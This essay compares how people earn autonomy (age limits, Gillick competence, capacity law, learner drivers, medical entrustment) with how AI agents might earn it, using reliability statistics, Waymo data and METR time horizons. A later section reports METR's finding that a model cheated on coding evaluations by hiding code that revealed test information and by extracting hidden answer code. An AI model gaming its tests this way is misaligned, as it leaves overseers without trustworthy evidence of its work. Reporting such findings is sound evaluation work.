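In *Sailing Alone*, Anderson and Claassen (2012) use her case to present what they call the demarcation dilemma. If like cases deserve like treatment, anyone competent to sail alone should be free to do so, whatever their age. Yet a society that treated children strictly according to their competence would seem to neglect the fact that childhood is a distinct stage of life with a definite end.

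Anderson and Claassen argue that an age limit is one part of a "regime of childhood". This regime limits children's liability, gives parents a duty to supervise them, and is meant to give children a setting in which to develop autonomy. They conclude that there are good reasons not to let individual children qualify for adulthood by meeting criteria that ignore age.

A sharp legal line can be justified even though ability grows gradually, partly because adulthood is a regime, a set of rights and duties that have to change together. If a 14-year-old qualified early as an adult, her parents would no longer have to supervise her, and a court that would have released her from a foolish contract could now hold her to it. Shopkeepers, employers and judges all need to know when this has happened, and they can all check a date of birth. Early qualification might also spoil childhood for those who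 tried for it, particularly if their parents were the ones who wanted it.

A critic could reply that Dekker had asked only to sail, not to become an adult. An authority could have tested her seamanship and her judgment in bad weather, then let her go without changing the rest of her legal position. The case for an age limit does seem much stronger for adult status as a whole than for a single activity, where a test can be specific.

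### Testing for one decision

English law has had a test of this kind since the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). The health department had issued guidance implying that, in exceptional cases, a doctor could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed with her and favoured a fixed limit of 16, partly because the public has an interest in the law being certain.

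The House of Lords reversed this decision. Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old couldn't validly consent to having a broken arm set. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide about medical treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". He objected to "fixed limits where nature knows only a continuous process", and thought Parliament should set any such limits the country wanted.

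The test is demanding. For contraception, Lord Scarman said, a girl must understand the medical advice and also be mature enough to appreciate the moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and its termination, and the risks to her health of having sex at her age. His insistence on maturity partly answers an old objection. In an 1860 case that he quoted, Chief Justice Cockburn had refused to let a clever girl reach the age of discretion early, because her precocity might lead her to "irreparable injury". Cockburn worried, in effect, that she would have an adult's intellect without an adult's maturity. He guarded against this by relying on a fixed age, while Lord Scarman asked the doctor to check that the girl was mature enough.

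Lord Scarman acknowledged that this gives doctors a great deal of power. He accepted the resulting uncertainty because it kept the law in line with the fact that many girls can make sensible decisions before 16, and he relied on the medical profession to discipline doctors who abused their discretion. A test therefore moves some of the required trust from the person taking it to the person giving it, in this case the doctor.

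Practitioners now use the Gillick test well beyond contraception. *Gillick Competence*, guidance from ABDO, the professional body for British dispensing opticians, explains that how much a child must understand depends on how serious the decision is. A child might therefore be competent to choose her own glasses but not to refuse an operation.

Gillick competence relies on shown capacity, though not on a track record. A girl may never have made a serious medical decision before, but she has to show the doctor in conversation that she understands the one she is about to make.

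### Assuming that adults can decide

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone in England and Wales must assume that a person aged 16 or over has the capacity to make a decision unless somebody establishes that she lacks it. She doesn't have to prove her capacity, and an unwise decision isn't enough to establish that she lacks it.

Consider a woman with dementia whose daughter thinks she can no longer decide whether to sell her house. Under the tests in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an assessor would have to ask whether the woman can do four things:

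- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of selling and of not selling
- retain it, although retaining it for a short time can be enough
- use or weigh it in reaching a decision
- communicate the decision by any means.

If she can't do one of them, and the cause is an impairment of her mind or brain, she lacks capacity for this decision at this time. She may still be able to decide what to spend her pension on. If an infection has made her confused, she may be able to decide about the house next week. According to the official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test doesn't concern "any theoretical ability to make decisions generally".

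Before the assessor concludes this, people must have taken all practicable steps to help the woman decide. They might explain the sale in simple language or with pictures, or talk to her somewhere she feels comfortable. If she can't follow a solicitor's letter but then follows a simple explanation, she counts as able to understand.

This duty is a legal requirement to look for latent capability. It resembles elicitation, in which evaluators try to get an AI system to show the most it can do on a task. Both are justified because failure under poor conditions is weak evidence of inability. But an assessor who helps the woman decide is trying to preserve her freedom, while evaluators often try to bring out an AI system's hidden abilities so that someone can restrict them.

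The law thus combines presumed and shown capacity, and age determines which applies. The day before her sixteenth birthday, a girl has to satisfy a doctor that she understands the treatment, but the day after it, anyone who doubts her capacity to consent has to show that she lacks it. Her mind has hardly changed in between, but unclear evidence no longer prevents her from consenting.

### Why the testing stops

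Adults differ greatly in how well they make decisions, so presuming capacity in all of them may seem arbitrary. John Rawls offered a way of thinking about this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He based equal justice on moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. People have this capacity to different degrees, but Rawls treated having enough of it as a range property, like being inside a circle. A point near the centre and a point just within the edge are equally inside the circle.

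The geometry shows that equal status is consistent with unequal ability, but not why anyone should care only about which side of the edge a person is on. A critic may ask why ability, if it matters so much at the threshold, stops mattering immediately above it.

The political philosopher Ian Carter argues in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that respect for people's dignity requires others to treat them as opaque. Once someone has the minimum capacities of a moral agent, others should not look inside her to measure how much of those capacities she has. Suppose a government examined every citizen's judgment each year and gave the best performers more votes. Many people would find this insulting even if the examination were perfectly accurate. On Carter's account, the insult comes from the government grading its citizens as agents at all.

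Carter's argument against continued testing is strongest when a person's decisions mainly affect herself, or when she shares in political power as an equal, but weak when she wants permission to do something risky to others. Hospitals keep assessing their surgeons and airlines their pilots, and hardly anyone thinks this violates their dignity. Surgeons and pilots exercise special powers over other people's lives, and the assessment concerns whether they are fit to do so, a narrower question than whether they are fit to run their own lives.

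### Learner drivers

Driving is risky to others, and many places now license young drivers in stages. A learner may drive only with an experienced adult in the car. After several months, and usually a driving test, she gets an intermediate licence, which lets her drive alone but typically not late at night or with several teenage passengers. A full licence comes later. The intermediate stage gives her practice while keeping her out of the conditions in which beginners have many of their worst crashes.

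The Cochrane systematic review *Graduated Driver Licensing for Reducing Motor Vehicle Crashes Among Young Drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) covered 34 studies of these schemes. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and injury crashes fell by a median of 21%. The size of the drop varied widely between places, but crash rates fell in all of them.

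These rates are per head of population, so part of the fall presumably came from teenagers driving less. It is also uncertain what the stages teach. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that across the United States, stronger schemes were associated with fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but somewhat more among 18-year-olds. The 18-year-olds may have had too little practice in the conditions the scheme had kept them away from, or they may have waited to start driving until 18, when many states no longer apply the scheme.

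A graduated licence relies mostly on shown capacity, because the driver has to pass a test and keep a reasonably clean record. But it also depends on an assumption that she has been learning. Nobody from the licensing authority sits beside her during the intermediate stage, and a teenager who hardly drove for six months will have as clean a record as one who drove every day.

### Junior doctors

Senior doctors supervise their trainees closely. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors should grant trainees independence one task at a time. He called these tasks entrustable professional activities. They might include admitting a patient to hospital or delivering a baby after an uncomplicated pregnancy. For each activity, the supervisor places the trainee at one of five levels of independence.

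| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Carries out the task |
| 2 | Carry out the task | Stays in the room |
| 3 | Carry out the task | Stays close enough to come quickly |
| 4 | Carry out the task alone | Is not on hand |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Leaves the supervision to the trainee |

The same trainee may be at level 4 for admitting patients and level 2 for deliveries. The levels describe how much supervision she needs, so they resemble the five roles that Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish for an agent's user. But a trainee has to earn each level, whereas a designer can choose the user's role.

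A supervisor considering level 4 will look first at the trainee's track record. Thirty normal deliveries without a mistake are good evidence that she can handle another normal one. But sooner or later a mother will bleed heavily, and the trainee may never have dealt with that. To let her work alone, the supervisor has to estimate how she would respond to cases she hasn't yet faced. Ten Cate therefore treats entrustment as a decision about the future, in which the supervisor knowingly accepts some risk.

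In *From Case-Based to Entrustment-Based Discussions*, Ten Cate and Reinier Hoff (2017) suggest a way to improve the estimate. After the trainee has treated a patient, the supervisor asks what she did, what she knows about the condition and what could have gone wrong. The supervisor then asks what she would have done if the patient had been pregnant, or if a test result had been unexpected. These questions take little time and look for latent capability, though answering them well in a calm discussion doesn't guarantee that she would respond well when treating a patient in the middle of the night.

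*The Ingredients of a Rich Entrustment Decision* (2020), by ten Cate and Carrie Chen, lists integrity, reliability, humility and agency alongside capability as qualities to weigh when deciding how far to trust a medical trainee. Humility includes recognising one's limits and asking for help, a propensity that can compensate for missing skill. A trainee who has never treated a severe haemorrhage but calls a consultant at the first sign of one may be safer to leave alone than a more gifted colleague who doesn't like to ask.

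Of the three methods, supervised practice collects by far the most evidence of what a person has actually done. Even so, supervisors can't avoid estimating what she has not yet shown. Their record of her work covers the ordinary cases, and the estimate covers the rest. (Sometimes people also trust someone in order to make her more trustworthy, a reason that belongs with the case for granting agents more autonomy.)

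### What a potential president may command

Even if latent capability counts for something in these decisions, a person's potential may not give her a claim to be treated as though she had already realised it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued against such a claim in *Abortion* (1980), where he considered whether potential persons have the rights of actual ones. In 1930 the six-year-old Jimmy Carter was a potential president of the United States, but this gave him no claim, not even a weak one, to command the army and the navy.

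The young Carter had not won an election, and he didn't yet have the abilities of a president. Those abilities were merely attainable, since he would acquire them only after decades of education and experience. The example is convincing about attainable capability, because it would be absurd to obey a child for what he might later learn.

Whether it also counts against latent capability is less obvious. In December 1976, Carter had won the election but not yet taken office. He presumably had all the ability he would have a month later, though he had never shown it as president, but he still couldn't give orders to soldiers. That kind of authority comes from holding the office, not from latent or demonstrated ability.

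For the 15-year-old patient, by contrast, Lord Scarman treated sufficient understanding as a question of fact. If she understands enough, that understanding gives her the right to decide even before a doctor has asked her anything, and the doctor's questions only establish that she has the right. So latent capability can support a claim to a right that depends on the ability itself. But when someone wants power over other people's affairs, latent capability gives those people at most a reason to test or appoint that person.

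Potential can support other claims. Rawls extended the full protection of justice to infants because they have the capacity for moral personality, even though it is undeveloped. Feinberg himself argued that children have a right to an open future, which means that adults shouldn't close off choices the child may want to make when she grows up. But a child can have these claims to protection and education without having any authority.

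An agent that maintains a customer database acts on other people's records, so its position is closer to the president-elect's than to the patient's. If it could already carry out the yearly upgrade, that ability wouldn't entitle it to do so, but would give the company a reason to test it, perhaps by letting it upgrade a copy of the database. If the agent could manage the upgrade only after more training, that potential wouldn't be a reason to test it, though it may be a reason to train it.

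### How much carries over to AI agents

The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people's experience of supervising one another is a good guide to supervising AI agents. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he points out that people have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and have developed many ways to limit the damage. He expects most of these to work on agents too, and some to work better.

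His main example is the principle of least privilege, on which a worker gets access only to what her job requires. A new employee's key may open her own office but not her colleagues'. Managers can't apply this very strictly to people, because someone who does many different tasks in a week will need things nobody foresaw. But a company can make a separate copy of an AI agent for each task and put it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that contains only what the task requires. Nobody has to watch the copy closely. If the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again. Good results still go through the checks software companies already use for human programmers, such as automated tests, review by an experienced developer and a first release to perhaps 1% of users.

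The coding agent Claude Code asked Lee for permission before it ran potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand the requests, and he soon got tired of them and gave blanket permission for many common ones. He felt fairly safe because the agent had access only to the directory it was working in.

Confinement is attractive because a company that confines an agent well doesn't need to know as much about what the agent could do. But the company still needs to know whether the agent could get out, which is a question about latent capability. Confinement also doesn't suit every job. The database agent is useful because it changes real customer records, which a copy in a sandbox can't do. Lee's argument is most persuasive for work that people can inspect before it has any effect, and he assumes that people will keep the higher-level decisions for themselves.

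Lee mainly describes how to supervise. The standards people use for ending supervision are harder to apply to AI systems, because they depend on facts about human beings that may not be true of AI.

Of the three methods, age limits transfer least well to AI. They work because people develop in broadly similar ways, so a government can study thousands of teenagers and draw conclusions about others. A new AI model has no comparable population, because its developers may have trained it differently from its predecessor, and the time since its release is no evidence of its judgment.

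Tests also depend on shared development, though less obviously. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and concludes that she can cope with thousands of situations the test didn't include. This is reasonable because human abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who can join a busy motorway will almost certainly recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it. AI systems, however, can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) tested several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams, and found no level of difficulty, as people judge it, at which the models were reliably right. Later models are much better at such tasks, but their results can still be odd. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none,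 at least in a single run of each. An examiner of AI agents therefore has to test easy cases as well as hard ones. An agent that has redesigned a database without error might still merge the records of a father and son who share a name.

A track record is only useful if it belongs to the system that will do the work. A junior doctor who reaches level 4 on Friday will be much the same doctor on Monday, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent over the weekend and keep the name. The agent's track record would then come from a different model. Whoever keeps the record therefore needs to note exactly which model, scaffold and settings produced it.

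A hospital can't put a trainee through a thousand haemorrhages to see how often she panics, but a company can put copies of an AI agent through a thousand simulated emergencies, and the results apply to every other copy with the same settings. People could therefore know far more about an agent before they trust it than they ever know about a person. But copying also spreads mistakes. A trainee's mistaken belief about a drug endangers her own patients, while an agent's mistaken rule about duplicate customers can damage the records of every company that uses it, possibly on the same night. Copies of one model may also be worse than independent doctors at catching one another's errors, because they may well make the same error and approve it.

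Human thresholds also rely partly on liability. When an 18-year-old gains the freedom to sign contracts, she becomes answerable for them, and a doctor who works alone knows she could lose her licence. These risks encourage care in situations that no test has covered, but, as Shajari noted, agents don't inherently respond to most such pressures. The company that deploys an agent or the developer that built it will have to bear the liability instead, which may well make the deploying company careful about which permissions it grants.

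Rights may be the most important difference. The presumption of capacity protects people from the wrong of losing control over their own lives because someone else doubts their judgment. Preventing that wrong is worth letting some people make disastrous decisions. Unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own that matter in a similar way, an agent kept under review a year longer than necessary hasn't suffered an injustice. Its owner has lost time and money, perhaps a great deal of both, and can weigh that loss against the damage an unreviewed mistake would do. She has no duty to presume that the agent is fit to work alone, and Carter's objection to looking inside people gives her no reason to stop testing it once it has passed.

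## The case for trusting only what has been shown

A company can avoid most arguments about hidden abilities by granting an agent autonomy based only on its track record in the kind of work in question. The argument for this rule has three premises.

1. People should grant autonomy only on evidence that others can check.
2. A track record is the best evidence of this kind.
3. Estimates of what an agent could do, but has not done, are too speculative to justify either granting a permission or refusing one.

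Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, defend a similar position. They describe four stages, from agents that only make recommendations to agents that act alone under written policies and audits. They argue that an agent should advance because of "demonstrated reliability, alignment, and operational safety rather than assumptions of readiness". Their other paper, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), takes driverless cars as its model. Early driver-assistance systems helped keep a car in its lane while the driver kept both hands on the wheel, and engineers automated more of the driving as the technology matured. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with an email agent but don't test the framework, so the case for it depends on more general reasons.

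### The attractions of a record

One reason to base autonomy on what an agent has done is that its developer then gains by making it reliable and keeping good logs. If autonomy depended on somebody's estimate of the agent's potential, the developer might gain more by persuading the person making the estimate. A record can also mislead, because a developer can improve it by giving the agent easy work or by not looking hard for failures. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that aggregate safety figures for driverless cars can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

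Claims about records can also be refuted. If a developer claims that its agent gets fewer than one merge in a hundred wrong, a few bad weeks can show this is false. The claim that the agent could manage the yearly upgrade with the right prompt is much harder to refute, because after every failure somebody can suggest another prompt. A claim that the agent has a hidden ability to do harm is just as hard to refute.

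The rule also treats systems equally. Two agents with the same record on the same work get the same permissions, even if one comes from a famous laboratory and the other from an unknown company. This is fair to small developers but also hard on them, because a new agent has no record, however good it is, and can't build one unless somebody lets it practise under review.

### Evidence that others can check

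Requiring checkable evidence is easiest to defend when someone other than the agent's owner bears the risk. A person who lets an agent sort her holiday photographs can act on a hunch. But a company's customers never agreed to trust their records to a hunch by the head of operations, and if the agent loses an order history, they can reasonably ask what the company knew about the agent beforehand.

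Checking a claim usually takes more than a published number. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and adjusts those figures for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. These choices seem reasonable, but each one affects the result. Waymo therefore lists the federal crash reports it used so that other researchers can repeat the calculation.

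The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, did its own study of 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The two studies cover different periods, so they aren't exact replications, but their close agreement is better evidence than Waymo's figure alone.

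Outsiders have less access to most evaluations of AI models. When the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR (2026) states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

A company may have good reasons to keep its evidence private. The database agent's log, for instance, contains customers' addresses, so the company can't publish it but can show it to an auditor. The premise is plausible if "others" means someone independent with enough access to find mistakes. But evidence that is easy to check can still be irrelevant. A complete log of 300 corrected postcodes helps very little in deciding whether to let an agent delete records.

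### What 300 clean changes prove

The premise that a track record is the best evidence depends partly on how much a record can prove. The administrator in the database example has reviewed 300 changes and found no serious errors. Suppose that the agent makes a serious error in a proportion p of its changes, and that each change is independent of the others. The chance that one change is clean is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

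(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean changes, it gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. This means that an agent with an error rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 changes cleanly, not that the true error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

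The agent's serious error rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the administrator can't tell this from the 300 changes. If the agent makes 50 changes a day, an error rate of 1% would mean a serious error every other day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean changes. She reviews ten per working day, so the first 300 took six weeks and 30,000 would take about 12 years. A single serious error would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and she would need about 47,000 changes.

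Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate the chance of future success directly. Suppose someone begins with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Counting changes instead of hours gives nearly the same result. After 300 clean changes, the chance that the next 10 will all be clean is about 97%. The chance is 50% for the next 300 and about 1% for the next 30,000. The administrator could reasonably be more optimistic if she already knew something good about the agent, but her extra confidence would come from that knowledge rather than from the 300 changes.

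### Errors over many steps

Agents often do jobs with many steps, and small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how quickly the requirements grow.

| Reliability per step | Clean trials that would support it | Chance of 10 clean steps | Chance of 100 clean steps | Chance of 1,000 clean steps |
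|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures matter most when one error spoils the whole job. An agent that tests its work and repairs its mistakes can do much better than the table suggests, and one whose early mistakes cause later ones can do worse. A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by counting whole jobs as trials, but it will collect trials more slowly, because 300 clean jobs of 100 steps each take as long as 30,000 single steps.

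### Hundreds of millions of miles

A record is especially weak evidence about rare disasters. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

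That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at the same level of confidence. Demonstrating safety takes far fewer miles for more common types of failure. Without any failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

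When Kalra and Paddock did these calculations, Google's fleet of 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Infobae reports that Waymo added 50 million of those miles in the three months after the previous report, so the total has presumably passed 275 million by now.

Waymo's record is strong evidence on injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had about 58.

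The evidence on deaths is still thin. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider, who died. The human benchmark counts every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though few people would blame the taxi. Even if this is the only death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to support the claim that 275 million miles with no deaths would have supported. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

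Waymo also couldn't have collected this record before it had permission to drive without a human, because the record counts only driverless miles. If the authorities had insisted on a sufficient record first, they could never have let Waymo begin. Waymo treats the figures as retrospective and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready. Test drives with a person at the wheel provide some evidence beforehand. But when that person takes over to prevent a crash, engineers have to estimate behaviour that the car didn't show.

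Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit in aviation. The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure from a single system over 30 years. By the formula above, someone who starts without an opinion would have to watch the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running another billion without failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is confident of such reliability after an ordinary amount of testing must have been nearly as confident before it.

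The confidence must then come from somewhere else, such as a simple design or long experience with very similar systems. Another option is to add safeguards so that the system doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline for nuclear plants under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. A nightly backup could similarly protect the database. If the company can reverse a bad merge in five minutes, 300 clean changes may be enough to let the agent merge records alone. But no practical number of clean merges would be enough if the agent could also delete the backups.

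Testing copies of a software agent is much quicker than testing cars or aircraft, and the database agent could perhaps get through 30,000 trials in a night. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They argued that other doubts then become more important, especially whether the test software and the method for judging the results are trustworthy. No administrator will read 30,000 merges carefully. If a second AI model checks them and makes the same mistakes as the agent, the agent's record may look spotless even though it contains errors.

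### When the calculation stops applying

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, somebody notices the failures, and neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strigini's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, defends Kalra and Paddock's argument and states its main assumption, which is the last of these conditions. Each condition can easily fail for an AI agent.

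Littlewood and Strigini worried about even small changes to a program, because an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure. An update that replaces the model behind the database agent is a far bigger change, so the count of clean changes should strictly go back to zero.

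The supplier's history helps somewhat, but less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, someone who began with no opinion about it should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a supplier's last four updates all met the company's standard, the fifth has a 5/6 probability, or about 83%, of meeting it too. The company can get better evidence by giving the new model the same 300 requests on a copy of the old database and examining every case in which its changes differ from the originals.

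A new tool can matter just as much, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the agent used to edit one record at a time and now has a tool that edits thousands. It may misunderstand instructions as often as before, but each misunderstanding can now damage thousands of records instead of one. The tool could also make new kinds of error possible, such as applying a correct change to the wrong table.

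The condition that the tasks stay the same can fail even when nobody changes them, because a total may combine different kinds of work. If 280 of the agent's 300 changes were corrected postcodes and only 20 were merges, the bound on its error rate for merges is about 14% (using the exact formula, which gives slightly less than 3/n for so few trials). Averages over places can mislead in the same way. Clubic reports that the IIHS study found Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin.

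Trials are often less independent than they look. The agent's 300 changes may have come in ten batches of 30, each from a single spreadsheet in which every entry had the same fault. If the agent handled the first entry correctly, it would almost certainly handle the other 29 correctly. In the worst case the company has only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 26%.

Unnoticed failures weaken the record further. If the administrator notices only half of the serious errors, her 300 clean reviews support a bound of 2% rather than 1%, and if she notices one in ten, the bound is about 10%. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, has warned that current data collection on driverless cars isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, according to Infobae. An agent that maintains a database faces a more immediate version of this problem. The administrator's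 reviews are how the company finds errors, so once it grants the agent autonomy, it loses its main source of new evidence about whether the agent still deserves it. The company will need another way to find mistakes, such as checking a random sample of changes each week. (Whether the agent will behave as well without review as it did under review is a further question.)

### Time horizons

The database agent's record covers a narrow range of work. METR uses a measure called the time horizon to try to summarise demonstrated capability across tasks of very different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might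 take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

METR estimates the horizon as follows.

1. It finds out, or estimates, how long skilled people take to complete each task in its suite. The suite it used for GPT-5.6 Sol has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.
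2. It has the model attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters a great deal when deciding how much autonomy to allow. On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The same test results therefore support two different descriptions of the model, and neither success rate would be acceptable for unreviewed changes to customer records.

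By a rough calculation, if the curve through these two points kept its shape, the model would reach 90% success on tasks that take a person about 7 minutes, and 99% on tasks that take about 7 seconds. The 7-second figure is too far beyond what a suite of this size can support to be taken literally, but the calculation suggests that a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on much shorter tasks. The 50% figure is useful for comparing models because it comes from the middle of the curve, where the data are most informative. An autonomy threshold usually concerns the end of the curve where failures are rare, and measuring that end requires far more trials.

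The uncertainty is large even in the middle of the curve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

### One model, three horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that demonstrated capability can also depend on what evaluators count as success. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

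| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

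Each treatment suits a different question. Somebody who wants to know whether Sol will do the assigned work should count cheating as failure, because a customer who asks for working software has no use for a program that merely passes the tests. But this may underestimate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would exclude the cheating attempts, on the ground that they weren't directed at the task, but this leaves so little evidence that the confidence interval is enormous. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for coding it didn't do, although they do show some skill at finding weaknesses in a test, which a security officer would want to know about.

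This is a problem for the argument that a track record avoids speculation. The evaluators could observe every one of Sol's attempts and had an explicit definition of cheating, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 20. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the record partly reflects METR's choice of wording.

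A supporter of the rule could reply that a company doesn't need to settle Sol's horizon, because an agent that often exploits its tests has a bad record on the kind of honesty that unsupervised work requires, whichever of the three numbers is right. This reply is persuasive, but the record it relies on is mainly evidence of propensity, and a model that never cheated could still lack the ability to do the work.

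### Estimating what nobody has seen

The remaining premise is that estimates of unshown ability are too speculative to count. Applied strictly, it would also rule out relying on track records, because the company wants to know about next year's changes, which the agent hasn't made yet. Littlewood and Strigini describe predictions of software reliability as sophisticated extrapolation, and the administrator's prediction from her 300 reviews is a simpler case. Predicting the next merge from 300 merges takes much less extrapolation than predicting an upgrade of the whole database.

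A more defensible premise would be that an estimate should count for less the further it goes beyond the evidence. This still favours track records, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between shown and latent capability. A well-supported estimate about a new task could also count for more than an old record from a different model.

Often nobody has to rely on the estimate for long, because the company can test the agent on a copy of the database. A supporter of the rule can welcome such a test, since the permission still depends on the results. (Some people go further and argue that the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do, which Anthropic calls deployment overhang, is itself a reason to grant more autonomy.)

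The premise is harder to defend when deciding whether to refuse an agent permission. A company that ignores an agent's unproven ability to do good work loses time until it can run a test, but if it ignores an unproven ability to do harm, the agent keeps whatever access it already has and may first demonstrate that ability by causing an accident.

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data*, the federal figures showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. If only crashes in Phoenix had counted, Waymo would have had no reason to pause service there. It may well have seen near misses, or trouble in other cities, and a supporter of the rule could fairly include these in the track record. But Waymo would still be using them to estimate the chance of a kind of crash it hadn't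 yet had in Phoenix.

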